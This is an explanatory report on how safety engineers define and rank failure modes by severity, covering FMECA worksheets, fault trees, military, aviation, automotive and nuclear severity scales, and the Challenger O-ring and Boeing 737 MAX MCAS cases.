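# How engineering safety analysis ranks the failure modes of a technology by severity, and how the rankings are applied to AI

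## What a failure mode is and what makes one worse than another

A failure mode is a way that something can fail. A valve can stick shut, stick open, leak or burst, and each affects the surrounding plant differently. Safety engineers try to list a design's failure modes before anyone relies on it, work out the consequences of each, and rank them by the harm they could do, so that they can spend money and redesign effort on the worst ones first. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an analyst starts with single parts and works forwards to the consequences for the system. Analysts who add a ranking call it FMECA, where the C stands for criticality. In fault tree analysis, the analyst starts with one unwanted event, such as an engine getting no fuel, and works backwards to the combinations of faults that could cause it. Engineers developed both methods for weapons, spacecraft and reactors,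 and researchers now also apply them to AI systems.

### Mechanism, mode and effect

A failure mechanism is the process that produces a failure mode, such as corrosion or fatigue. A failure effect is what the mode does to the part, the next level up and the whole system. *Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1993), a Reliability Analysis Center guide for the US military and its contractors, illustrates the difference between mechanism and mode with a transistor. The mechanism is a crack in the die, the semiconductor chip inside, and it causes an open circuit, the mode, which an engineer can measure from outside.

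Whether an event counts as a mechanism, a mode or an effect depends on the level of the system under study. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) illustrate this in *Fault Tree Handbook*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's manual on fault tree analysis, with a system that feeds fuel to an engine. One subsystem consists of a valve and the actuator that moves it. If corrosion makes the actuator's stem bind, the valve cannot open and no fuel flows.

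| What happens | For the actuator | For the valve | For the subsystem | For the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The actuator's stem corrodes | Mechanism | | | |
| The stem binds | Mode | Mechanism | | |
| Valve unable to open | Effect | Mode | Mechanism | |
| No fuel gets through the subsystem | | Effect | Mode | Mechanism |

The third row describes a single event that three engineers would classify differently. For the engineer in charge of the subsystem, "valve unable to open" is a mechanism, because it explains why no fuel came through. For the valve's designer it is a failure mode, and for the actuator's designer it is the effect of a jammed stem. An effect can also occur far from the part that failed. The International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, Electropedia, allows for consequences within or beyond the boundary of the failed item (*failure effect*, 2015).

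A list of failure modes means little until its author has defined the system and said how finely the analysis divides it. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, NASA's update of the 1981 manual, report that analysts more often divide a system too finely than not finely enough. A single valve can have more than a hundred parts, and failure data for most of them are sparse or don't exist. Stamatelatos and colleagues generally advise stopping at valves, pumps and identifiable human errors, provided that the analysis still captures shared dependencies such as a common power supply.

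### Faults that are not failures

Vesely and colleagues distinguish between "fault" and "failure", which mean nearly the same thing in ordinary speech. Their example is a relay, a switch that closes when a voltage reaches it. If the voltage arrives and the relay stays open, the relay has failed. If the relay closes at the wrong moment because an upstream component sent it a voltage by mistake, the relay has worked correctly, but the circuit may now be in a bad state. They call this a fault, a term that covers every failure as well as cases like this one, in which the part itself has not failed.

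Vesely and colleagues' second example is a drawbridge. One leaf flips up a few feet without warning because the attendant gave the command at the wrong time. The bridge did not fail, since it opened on command, but the opening was still a fault, and the analyst has to count the attendant as part of the system to explain it. They conclude that a proper description of a fault has to state both what the condition is and when it occurs, because a raised bridge is a fault only if it should have been down.

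Other engineers use the words differently. Electropedia defines a failure as an event, the loss of the ability to perform as required, and a fault as the resulting state. Under these definitions, the relay that obeyed a false signal still has not failed, but "fault" no longer covers everything that goes wrong. The rest of this report uses the handbook's definitions.

### Severity, likelihood, risk and hazard

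Severity is how bad the consequence of a failure is, regardless of how likely the failure is. The Reliability Analysis Center's guide defines severity by the worst possible consequence, which analysts grade by injury, property damage, system damage and loss of the mission. Risk combines severity and likelihood. Criticality is the rank of a failure mode based on its severity and probability together. Engineers do not always distinguish these terms. For example, the guide describes "high risk items" as those whose failure would endanger personnel or jeopardize the mission, a description based only on severity.

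A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, whether or not any part has failed. A tank of high-pressure gas, for example, is a hazard even when every weld holds. Vesely and colleagues describe preliminary hazard analysis, in which engineers start from such dangerous conditions early in the design and then look for events that could turn one into an accident.

The severity of a failure mode depends heavily on the system around the part. Vesely and colleagues give the example of two amplifiers in parallel, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. Open circuits make up 90% of an amplifier's failures, short circuits 5%, and 28 other modes the remaining 5%. An open circuit in one amplifier does not affect the system, because the other keeps working. A short in either one takes down the whole system, so shorts are critical even though they are much rarer.

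An analyst who ignores modes can get the total badly wrong in either direction. Treating any amplifier failure as fatal gives a probability of system failure of 2 in 1,000. Assuming that the system fails only if both amplifiers fail, independently, gives 1 in a million. Vesely and colleagues separate the modes, count the 28 miscellaneous ones as critical to be on the safe side, and get

$$2 \times (0.05 + 0.05) \times 10^{-3} = 2 \times 10^{-4}$$

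or 2 in 10,000. That is ten times lower than the pessimistic figure and two hundred times higher than the optimistic one. (The chance that both amplifiers fail open adds less than 1 in a million, so leaving it out does no harm.)

A spare part can protect against one failure mode while making another more likely. Stamatelatos and colleagues describe two valves in parallel, in an operation with two phases. At least one valve must open in each phase, and both must be shut at the end of it. If one valve sticks shut, the other can still open, but if either sticks open, the system has failed. They assume that in each phase a valve has a 1 in 10,000 chance of not opening and a 2 in 10,000 chance of not closing. The system then fails 8 times in 10,000, essentially always because a valve stayed open. With the same failure rates, a single valve would fail about 6 times in 10,000, twice by sticking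 shut and four times by sticking open. So the second valve makes failure somewhat more likely overall. It may still be worth having if no flow is much worse than flow that nobody can stop, but deciding that requires judging the severity of each outcome as well as its probability.

The severity of a failure also depends on what has already failed. Losing one of two redundant pumps only degrades a system, but losing it when the other is already out disables the system.

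### Primary, secondary and command faults

Vesely and colleagues sort component faults into three classes, and distinguish two of them using the example of a tank designed to withstand pressures up to *p*₀.

- If the tank ruptures below *p*₀ because of a defective weld, that is a primary fault: the part broke under conditions it should have survived.
- If the tank ruptures at a pressure above *p*₀, that is a secondary fault, because the conditions went beyond what the part was built for.
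- A command fault is the proper operation of a component at the wrong time or in the wrong place. Here the handbook's example is an arming device in a warhead, which closes too soon because something upstream sent it an erroneous signal.

Primary and secondary faults generally involve a part that breaks, so engineers usually call them primary and secondary failures. Stamatelatos and colleagues also count it as a command fault when a component does nothing because its signal or power never arrived.

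The classes serve mainly as a checklist. For any fault in a single component, the analyst should look for all three kinds of cause. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that analysts may leave out secondary failures because they tacitly assume the system will stay within its design conditions, and that many fault trees have omitted one class or another through "shortcut thinking". An older worksheet, which engineers used to good effect on the Minuteman III missile programme, had two extra columns to prevent these omissions. One was for the upstream component that could command the fault, and the other was for the conditions that could cause a secondary failure.

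### Three meanings of "secondary"

"Secondary" has two other meanings in the same field. Many engineers use it for a failure caused by another failure. Electropedia defines *secondary failure* this way (2015), and the Reliability Analysis Center uses the term in the same sense when it says an FMECA can reveal primary failures that may cause costly secondary ones. The glossary in GlobalSpec's *Reliability, Maintainability and Risk*, an engineering textbook, also uses "secondary" only for a failure caused by an earlier one. It uses "misuse" for a failure from operation outside the specified stress, which is close to the handbook's secondary failure.

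The two definitions can conflict. Stamatelatos and colleagues count damage from a micrometeoroid as a secondary fault because the part was not qualified for the impact. Under Electropedia's definition of *primary failure* (1986), the same damage is primary because no other item failed.

The remaining meaning of "secondary" is the everyday one, second in importance. A secondary failure mode in this sense is one that designers or regulators judged beforehand to matter less than another. That judgement can be wrong, as it was for several bridges that collapsed in ways their designers had hardly worried about.

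From here on, this report uses a separate term for each meaning. A *secondary failure*, as in the handbook, is the failure of a part under conditions beyond those it was designed for. A *consequential failure* is one that an earlier failure sets off. A *lower-ranked failure mode* is one that designers or regulators considered less important. One event can be all three. Suppose a plant's designers give little thought to a tank bursting because a relief valve protects it. The valve jams, the pressure climbs past *p*₀ and the tank ruptures.

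### Where the practice came from

Engineers investigated failures after the fact long before they listed them in advance. In the 1830s the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia, with money from the US Treasury, ran experiments to find out why steamboat boilers burst. Britain's Boiler Explosions Act of 1882 required owners to report explosions to the Board of Trade, which could order an inquiry. Such investigations started with a failure and worked back to its cause. In 1949 the US military issued MIL-P-1629, a procedure for supposing that each part of a design fails and tracing what follows. Barsalou (2024), in *75 Years of FMEAs*, accepts 1949 as the method's starting date but notes that authors disagree about both the year and the organisation that originated it. The foreword to the Society of Automotive Engineers' *Recommended Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (FMEA) Practices for Non-Automobile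 Applications* (2001) places the first formal methods in the aerospace industry of the early 1960s, and the Reliability Analysis Center credits NASA. Some of this disagreement may arise because the title page of the Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), or MIL-STD-1629A, lists only documents of 1974 and 1977 as its predecessors.

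FMEA gained ground in spaceflight partly because NASA disliked the results of a rival approach. Stamatelatos and colleagues recount that, early in the Apollo programme, the calculated chance of landing astronauts on the Moon and bringing them home was unacceptably low. NASA then avoided such calculations until after the Challenger accident of 1986, and relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods. In aviation, SAE's *Design Analysis Procedure for Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1967) was published by September 1967, and FMEA was a standard part of aerospace design by the 1980s. In nuclear power, a 1975 guide to the reliability of reactor protection systems included a detailed FMEA. That year, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff and contractors also began taking a course on fault trees, which more than 200 people had attended by the time its text became the *Fault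 Tree Handbook*. Stamatelatos and colleagues date the nuclear industry's own use of probabilistic risk assessment to the years after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

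## How a failure mode is given its severity class

Analysts rank failure modes on a worksheet, with a row for each way each part can fail. The best-known version is in the Department of Defense's MIL-STD-1629A. In 1993, the Reliability Analysis Center considered that standard's procedures the most widely accepted in military and commercial industry. A design engineer, a reliability engineer or an independent evaluator can fill in the worksheet if they thoroughly understand how the system works. The analyst enters the severity class near the end of the row, after working out what the failure would do.

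### The columns and the four categories

Before filling in the rows, the analyst describes what the system does in each phase of its mission, defines what will count as a failure, and draws block diagrams that show which functions depend on which. Analysts usually start from individual parts and work upwards if they have detailed drawings. If the drawings don't yet exist, or the system is too complex for that approach, they start from its functions and work downwards. They then use a checklist to consider whether each item could operate too early, not operate when it should, operate intermittently, not stop when it should, lose its output, give a degraded output, or fail in some other way specific to the system.

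Analysts then trace what each failure mode does to the item itself (the local effect), to the assembly that contains it (the next higher effect) and to the whole system (the end effect). After that they choose one of four categories from the Department of Defense's standard:

| Category | Name | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| I | Catastrophic | "A failure which may cause death or weapon system loss", such as the loss of an aircraft, tank, missile or ship |
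| II | Critical | A failure that may cause "severe injury, major property damage, or major system damage" and loss of the mission |
| III | Marginal | A failure that may cause "minor injury, minor property damage, or minor system damage", with delay, loss of availability or a degraded mission |
| IV | Minor | A failure "not serious enough to cause injury" or to damage property or the system, though someone will have to do unplanned maintenance or repairs |

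Analysts assign the category according to the worst potential consequence, which is why the first three definitions use "may". An analyst who thinks a death is possible but very unlikely must still assign Category I. Analysts account for likelihood in the next stage, when they calculate criticality numbers. Category I also has no upper limit, so it includes both a failure that may kill one mechanic and one that may sink a ship with everyone aboard. It also includes a failure that may destroy an unmanned missile without hurting anyone.

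### A relief valve, column by column

Suppose that a compressor fills an air tank, which supplies the tools in a workshop. A pressure switch stops the compressor when the tank reaches its working pressure. If the pressure keeps climbing, a relief valve should open well before it reaches *p*₀, the most that the tank can withstand. An analyst might fill in the worksheet like this for two of the valve's failure modes:

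| Column | Valve sticks shut | Valve sticks open |
|---|---|---|
| Identification number | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Item and function | Relief valve; lets air out if the pressure passes a set limit | Relief valve; lets air out if the pressure passes a set limit |
| Failure mode and cause | Does not open when it should; corrosion binds the stem | Does not close after opening; dirt holds it off its seat |
| Mission phase | Filling the tank | Filling the tank or holding pressure |
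| Local effect | No air passes through the valve | Air escapes continuously |
| Next higher effect | The tank has lost its protection against overpressure | The tank cannot hold its working pressure |
| End effect | None while the pressure switch works; if the switch fails too, the tank may burst and kill someone | The tools stop until someone repairs the valve |
| Detection | None in normal running; a periodic test would reveal it | A hiss and a falling gauge |
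| Compensating provisions | The pressure switch; an operator watching the gauge can stop the compressor | An operator can connect a spare tank |
| Severity class | I | III |
| Remarks | Double failure; test the valve at fixed intervals | Reclassify if anything vital comes to depend on the air |

The stuck-shut valve is a Category I failure, but an analyst who applied only the rule that each failure is treated as the only one in the system might choose Category IV. If nothing else fails, the switch stops the compressor before the pressure reaches the valve's limit, and the stuck valve does no harm.

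The Department of Defense makes two exceptions that prevent this. For a safety device or a backup, the analyst must also assume the conditions that created the need for it, here a tank already over its limit. If nobody would notice the first failure, the analyst must look for a second one that could combine with it to produce a catastrophic or critical result. Both exceptions apply to the jammed valve, and the analyst must note on the worksheet that the end effect requires two failures.

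Sticking open gets a milder class only because this tank supplies air to tools. If the air were needed to start a hospital's emergency generator, a leak could lead to deaths, and both modes would be Category I.

When filling in the detection column, the analyst has to allow for other failures, possibly more important ones, with the same symptoms. A falling pressure reading, for example, could equally mean a cracked weld. The analyst should also consider what an operator might do wrong in response, such as running the compressor harder to restore the pressure.

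### Where the analyst stops, and which backups count

If analysts do not know how a failure would affect higher levels of the system, the Department of Defense has them base the class on the effect at the level they are analysing. The company that makes the relief valve may not know what kind of tank it will protect, so it could reasonably class "sticks shut" as marginal, while the workshop's analyst classes the same mode as catastrophic. Both classes are correct for their own analyses, but it would be a mistake for the workshop's analyst to copy the supplier's.

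Backups are harder to account for. A single failure point is an item whose failure brings down the system because no redundancy or alternative procedure makes up for it. Suppose the tank has no pressure switch and only one relief valve, which is therefore a single failure point. If the owner adds a second valve, the analyst can take the first off the list of single failure points. A burst tank would be just as deadly as before, so the change is justified only if the second valve will open in the conditions that jam the first. It may not, because damp air may have corroded both.

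The Department of Defense accepts that designers probably cannot remove every Category I and II failure mode. The contractor puts those that remain on a critical items list and puts the single failure points on a separate list. For each entry, the contractor must describe the design features that make the failure less likely, the tests and inspections that would catch it, and the past performance of this or a similar design, and must explain why the failure mode remains.

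### The Space Shuttle's booster joint

NASA's Critical Items List for the Space Shuttle used its own classes, which the Rogers Commission set out in its 1986 report on the Challenger accident. Criticality 1 meant that a component's failure would cause the loss of life or of the vehicle, Criticality 2 meant the loss of the mission, and Criticality 3 covered everything else. NASA added an R, for redundancy, when it credited a component with a backup. A 1R item could therefore cause the same losses as a Criticality 1 item, but only if its backup failed too.

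The letter mattered because NASA required most of the Shuttle's subsystems to be fail-safe, or able to suffer one failure and still bring the mission to a successful end. A Criticality 1 item broke this rule and needed a waiver. In March 1986, NASA officials said that Challenger had carried 748 Criticality 1 components (Los Angeles Times, 1986).

One of them was the joint between segments of the solid rocket boosters. Two rubber O-rings kept the burning gas inside the joint, and the second was meant to seal it if the first did not. The Rogers Commission traced the trouble to a 1977 test in which engineers filled a booster case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of an ignited motor. The contractor, Morton Thiokol, had expected pressure to close the joint more tightly, but the joint opened by as much as 0.052 inches, an effect engineers called joint rotation. Leon Ray, an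 engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, wrote that year that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. In 1979 he drafted a memo for his superior warning that the second O-ring could lose contact with the metal completely.

NASA nevertheless classed the joint as 1R on 24 November 1980. The entry's own text contradicted that class. According to the entry, nobody could verify the second seal once the motor passed about 40% of its maximum expected pressure, and nobody knew whether the seal would work if the first one failed after that. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the Shuttle programme at the time of the investigation, told the Commission that he would class an item with that description as Criticality 1.

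Marshall's managers changed the class to Criticality 1 on 17 December 1982 because of further tests that year. The new entry classified a leak past the first O-ring as "a single-failure point" and gave the effect as the loss of mission, vehicle and crew. According to the Rogers Commission, Glynn Lunney, the programme manager, approved the change after a telephone conversation, without convening his review board. L. Michael Weeks signed the waiver at headquarters on 28 March 1983, a week before the sixth Shuttle flight. Aldrich and a colleague said that NASA had approved the waiver so that the flight could go ahead, which Weeks denied.

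To get a waiver, NASA needed a "retention rationale", a written case for keeping the item. The Thiokol engineer who wrote the one for the joint cited leak tests, trial firings and the good record of the Titan III rocket, which had a similar joint with only one O-ring. The comparison was weaker than it looked, because the insulation in the Titan's joint fitted tightly enough to keep most of the gas away from the O-ring, whereas the Shuttle's O-rings had only putty in front of them. The Shuttle's joint also bent more easily, because Thiokol had lengthened one side of it to make room for the second O-ring, and this bending made the second O-ring unreliable as a backup.

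NASA commonly used the rationale this way. The National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988), an audit of NASA's safety review, found that NASA used these rationales to justify accepting designs "as is" and put little effort into finding ways to eliminate failure modes. The Department of Defense had made a similar complaint in 1980, in the foreword to its standard. It wrote that the greatest criticism of FMECA was probably how little it had done to improve designs, mainly because analysts worked too late and in isolation from the designers.

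### What managers took the new class to mean

After the change, managers at Marshall still counted on the second O-ring. Judson Lovingood told the Rogers Commission that the joint lacked a backup only if its parts were at the unfavorable extreme of their tolerances and the joint had already rotated. Lunney had also assumed that the joint would have two working seals most of the time. They may have been right about a typical flight, but the class the managers had accepted was based on the most adverse conditions, as NASA's procedure required.

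Most of the problem reports from Thiokol and Marshall still listed the shuttle's booster joint as 1R, the class for parts with a backup. One tracking system at Marshall did so until at least 7 March 1986, more than five weeks after the Challenger accident. In February 1985, a one-page chart for NASA's top-level flight review listed O-ring damage as an acceptable risk, partly because of redundancy.

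The second O-ring's reliability as a backup also depended on when the first one failed. In August 1985 Thiokol told Marshall that the second O-ring would seal during the first 170 milliseconds after ignition, was less likely to seal between 170 and 330 milliseconds, and had only a slight chance of sealing between 330 and 600. The joint was close to 1R at the start of ignition and clearly Criticality 1 less than half a second later. Worksheets have a column for the mission phase partly so that analysts can separate cases like this.

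Temperature also mattered, but the analysis of 1982 and 1983 had left it out because it considered only the geometry of the joint. In bench tests in 1985, Thiokol squeezed an O-ring between metal plates and then moved them apart. At 100°F the rubber stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. Challenger's joints were at 31°F when it launched on 28 January 1986, the twentieth flight since the waiver. A joint in the right-hand booster failed and all seven crew members died.

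### Why the flights continued

Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings, but it eroded one on the second flight, in November 1981. On a flight in April 1985, the first O-ring in a different joint, at the nozzle, never sealed. The second one held, although the gas eroded it too. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, then imposed a launch constraint, which should have stopped flights until engineers solved the problem or could show that it would not recur. He waived it for every flight that followed. The Rogers Commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol had accepted more and more risk, apparently because they "got away with it last time". Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared this to Russian roulette.

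The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different explanation in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. She argued that the managers largely followed NASA's rules and did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. Each time engineers and managers found damage, they analysed it and judged it tolerable, and that amount of damage became the starting point for the next judgement. She called this the normalisation of deviance.

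The number of critical items supports Vaughan, since a waiver for one component among 748 would not have seemed alarming. Weeks told the Commission that people in the programme had thought of the booster as "probably one of the least worrisome things". According to the Los Angeles Times, authority to fly with items that were not fail-safe had also passed from headquarters to the managers of individual components about two years before the accident.

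Other evidence in the Rogers Commission's report fits her account less well. Some engineers never came to see the damage as normal. Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol wrote in July 1985 that the same failure in a booster joint could cause "loss of human life". His colleague Robert Ebeling thought that Thiokol should stop shipping motors, though he admitted that he had not told the right people. Marshall also did not follow every rule. NASA required project offices to report launch constraints to the next level of management, and the Commission found that nobody had reported this one.

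Some scholars doubt cultural explanations in general. In *NASA Cultures*, part of a NASA history volume, La Porte calls organisational culture a "slippery concept" that attracts stiff criticism, though all three contributors still find it useful. This criticism applies less to Vaughan's account than to most, because she describes a specific sequence of decisions that historians can check against the records. Her account seems to explain the formal reviews well but the missing reports less well. Whichever explanation is right, the joint had the correct class on NASA's Critical Items List for the last three years, and the classification did not stop any launches.

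### One failure at a time

The worksheet's main limit is that it considers failures one at a time, largely because there are too many combinations to list. A system with 1,000 failure modes needs 1,000 rows for single failures, but it has 499,500 possible pairs and more than 166 million possible combinations of three. The Department of Defense tells analysts to identify combinations of failures that could be catastrophic or critical, but except for hidden failures and safety devices, a list of single parts gives them no systematic way to find those combinations.

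Two failures with one cause are especially easy to miss. For the booster joint, an analyst could have listed each O-ring in its own row and rated each failure tolerable because the other ring would still seal the joint. But rotation of the joint widened the gap that both rings had to seal, and cold made the rubber slow to expand into it. A fault tree handles this better because the analyst starts with gas escaping from the joint and asks what could make both seals fail.

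The worksheet also tends to cover a failure's effects only within one subsystem. The National Research Council noted that NASA's analysts traced each failure to its final effect only within the subsystem where it began. NASA used separate hazard analyses for dangers that crossed subsystem boundaries, including those from the environment or from how the crew and the machine worked together. The Department of Defense excluded software from MIL-STD-1629A altogether.

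## Severity scales for weapons, aircraft, cars and nuclear plants

MIL-STD-1629A puts any failure that may kill someone in its worst class. Engineers in other fields set a different threshold for their worst class and apply different rules to it, so a failure that is "catastrophic" in one industry may be ranked a class lower in another.

The US military grades possible accidents using MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). For large passenger aircraft, the Federal Aviation Administration's circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sets out the classes used with US rule 25.1309. The European Union's regulator, EASA, uses the same terms for probability in *CS-25 Amdt 28*. Car makers follow ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization, and grade hazards using its *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018). A third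 edition is in draft, including *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6*, which covers software. The nuclear industry uses the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which experts from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency developed in 1990, according to the IAEA's *INES User's Manual* (2009).

| Scale | What people grade with it | Classes | Where the top class begins | What counts |
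|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E | A possible accident with military equipment | 4 (Negligible) to 1 (Catastrophic) | One death, one permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage, or a $10 million loss | People, environment and money |
| Rule 25.1309 | A possible failure condition on a large aircraft | No safety effect, Minor, Major, Hazardous, Catastrophic | Two deaths, or any condition that prevents continued safe flight and landing | Safety margins, crew workload, injuries and deaths |
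| ISO 26262 | Possible harm from a malfunction in a car's electronics | S0 to S3 | Life-threatening injuries that the victim may not survive | Injuries and deaths |
| INES | A nuclear or radiological event that has happened | 0 to 7 | A release equivalent to tens of thousands of terabecquerels of iodine-131 | Doses and releases, damage inside the plant, lost safeguards |

Severity scales differ in how they classify a failure that kills one person. Under the definitions that NDIA, a US defence industry association, presented in 2012, an accident is Catastrophic if it kills one person or destroys $10 million of equipment. Critical starts at $1 million of damage and Marginal at $100,000. The FAA defines "multiple fatalities" as two or more, so it classifies a failure that kills one passenger as Hazardous, but one that kills a pilot as Catastrophic.

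ISO counts only harm to people, so a malfunction that wrecks an expensive car but injures nobody scores S0. An analyst can assign S3 if the crash carries more than a 10% chance of injuries at level 5 or 6, the top two levels of the Abbreviated Injury Scale. The severity score therefore depends partly on a probability, the chance of dying once the crash has happened.

### What each aircraft class requires

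For each class, the FAA sets the highest average probability per flight hour that it will normally accept. The last column below shows how often a failure exactly at that limit would occur if 1,000 aircraft of one type each flew 60,000 hours, or 60 million hours in all.

| Class | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | Expected occurrences in 60 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None | No limit |
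| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | 10⁻³ | 60,000 |
| Major | Significantly more work for the crew, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | 600 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to a few other people | 10⁻⁷ | 6 |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | 0.06 |

Sofema Aviation (2024), a training company, gives the same limit of one in a billion for Europe's top class. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the figure by starting from a goal of less than one accident in 10 million hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each one may use up a hundredth of the total:

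$$\frac{10^{-7}}{100} = 10^{-9}$$

The figure of 100 conditions is a round assumption, and the result depends on it. The FAA describes an extremely improbable condition as one not expected to occur in the entire life of an aircraft type. That is reasonable for a single condition, which at the limit would be expected to occur 0.06 times in 60 million flight hours, but a hundred such conditions would produce about six fatal accidents in the same period.

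The FAA treats these limits as guidelines. It may accept a calculated result of up to twice the limit for a Major condition and three times the limit for the two classes above. A result within the limit is some evidence of safety, but not necessarily enough. The FAA separately requires that no single failure cause a catastrophic condition. If a catastrophe takes two failures and the first could stay hidden for more than one flight, manufacturers generally have to keep the chance that the hidden failure is already present to 1 in 1,000. The other failure may then occur about once in a million hours, since 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹.

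Probability limits are hard to apply to software because it doesn't wear out and nobody can test every state of a complex system. The FAA therefore lets manufacturers rely on development assurance, a controlled process for checking requirements, design and code, and it expects more rigour where a malfunction would do more harm. The usual standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, has five levels, from A for code that could contribute to a catastrophe to E for code with no safety effect. At Level C, which corresponds to a Major failure condition, testers must run every statement at least once. At Level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. For example, if a program opens a valve when the pressure is high and a switch is on, they need tests that change only the pressure and tests that change only the switch.

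Unlike MIL-STD-1629A, the US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* includes techniques for software. Analysts combine the severity category with how much control the software has. A program that can fire a weapon by itself therefore gets more analysis and testing than one that only displays information to an operator, even if the worst outcome is the same.

### How a car hazard gets its integrity level

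Under ISO 26262, analysts score each hazard on exposure and controllability as well as severity. Exposure, from E0 to E4, is how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous, not how often the part fails. Controllability, from C0 to C3, is how likely the driver or others are to avoid the harm. Analysts look up the three scores in a table to find the Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL. The levels run from A to D. Hazards below A are classed as QM, which means the company's ordinary quality management is enough.

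As long as no score is zero, adding the three numbers gives the same answer as the table:

| S + E + C | Level |
|---|---|
| 10 | ASIL D |
| 9 | ASIL C |
| 8 | ASIL B |
| 7 | ASIL A |
| 6 or less | QM |

Suppose the motor in a car's electric power steering turns the front wheels without a command at 110 km/h in heavy traffic. The car may hit a barrier or another vehicle hard enough to kill, so severity is S3. People spend more than a tenth of their driving time on fast roads, so exposure is E4. Probably fewer than nine in ten drivers could be expected to avoid a crash at this speed, so controllability would be C3. The total is 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, or ASIL D.

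If the motor merely stops helping, the driver can still steer but has to push harder. A crash could be just as deadly, so severity stays the same, as does exposure. But an analyst who thinks that almost every driver would cope can choose C1, which lowers the total to 8 and the level to ASIL B. A malfunction that would cause only light injuries also scores 8 if drivers could hardly ever avoid them and exposure is E4.

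The level determines how carefully engineers must develop the part. For ASIL D software, ISO highly recommends the same test of individual conditions that aircraft makers use at Level A. One of its hardware targets for ASIL D is a rate of dangerous random failures below 10⁻⁸ per hour. This is ten times the limit for a catastrophic aircraft failure, but the two are not directly comparable because a car failure usually endangers fewer people and the driver may be able to stop.

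### Grading a nuclear event afterwards

INES grades events that have already happened, to help the public understand how serious they were, whereas the military, aircraft and car scales grade possible failures so that engineers can change the design. An INES level therefore doesn't set a permitted probability. *The International Nuclear Event Scale*, from Japan's atomic energy research agency (JAEA), divides the scale into incidents (Levels 1 to 3) and accidents (Levels 4 to 7), with each level about ten times more severe than the last. Events with no safety significance are at Level 0.

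Raters give an event the highest INES level it reaches on any of three criteria: radiation doses and releases, damage to barriers inside the plant, and loss of safeguards. Loss of safeguards alone can raise an event to Level 3 at most, even if no radiation escapes and nobody is hurt, so the scale partly accounts for what might have happened.

A rating after the event can also change as evidence comes in. The IAEA describes a system in which a final rating follows the first one, with an explanation of any difference. At Fukushima Daiichi, where three reactors melted down after the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011, Japan's nuclear regulator first rated the reactors separately at Level 5. In April it treated them as a single event and raised the provisional rating to Level 7, as NucNet's *Fukushima Daiichi INES Rating Increased to Level 7* reported. The regulator estimated that the plant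 had released 130 petabecquerels of iodine-131 and 6.1 of caesium-137. INES raters multiply caesium-137 by 40 to express it as an equivalent amount of iodine, which gives

$$130 + 40 \times 6.1 = 374 \text{ petabecquerels}$$

or 374,000 terabecquerels, well above the threshold for Level 7.

Japan's nuclear regulator estimated that the Fukushima accident released about a tenth as much radioactive material as Chernobyl. The two accidents would be one level apart if every INES level were a tenfold step, but both are rated Level 7, the highest level. Level 7 has no upper limit, although the levels below it are spaced by size.

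### The Boeing 737 MAX

Engineers who rate a failure's severity before it happens cannot check their rating against a measured release, and they may have to guess how people will respond. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how Boeing's guess about pilots determined the severity class it gave a fault in the 737 MAX.

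The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up when the aircraft flew at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Boeing added a function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to bring the nose down. It operated when the pilots were flying manually with the flaps up and a single angle-of-attack sensor gave a high enough reading. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later.

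Boeing classed unintended activation of MCAS in the normal flight envelope as Major, even if MCAS moved the stabilizer as far as its design allowed. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement and could counter it with the ordinary controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately trim away the extra force on the control column and, if the movement continued, follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabilizer, which included switching off the electric trim. In March 2016 Boeing changed MCAS to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall at low speed. Pilots tried the new version in a simulator, and Boeing kept the Major classification.

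The NTSB found that these simulator tests left out the cause of the problem, a faulty angle-of-attack sensor, which would have set off other warnings at the same time. Boeing made the stabilizer move as MCAS would move it, so the pilots felt the column get heavier, saw the trim wheel turn and noticed the nose dropping.

On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20° higher than the right one. The captain's stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, went off as the aircraft lifted its nose for take-off. The crew also received alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. After they raised the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed the nose back up, and MCAS pushed it down again. MCAS did this more than 20 times in one six-minute period, and the crew did not fully reverse the last few. All 189 people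 on board died.

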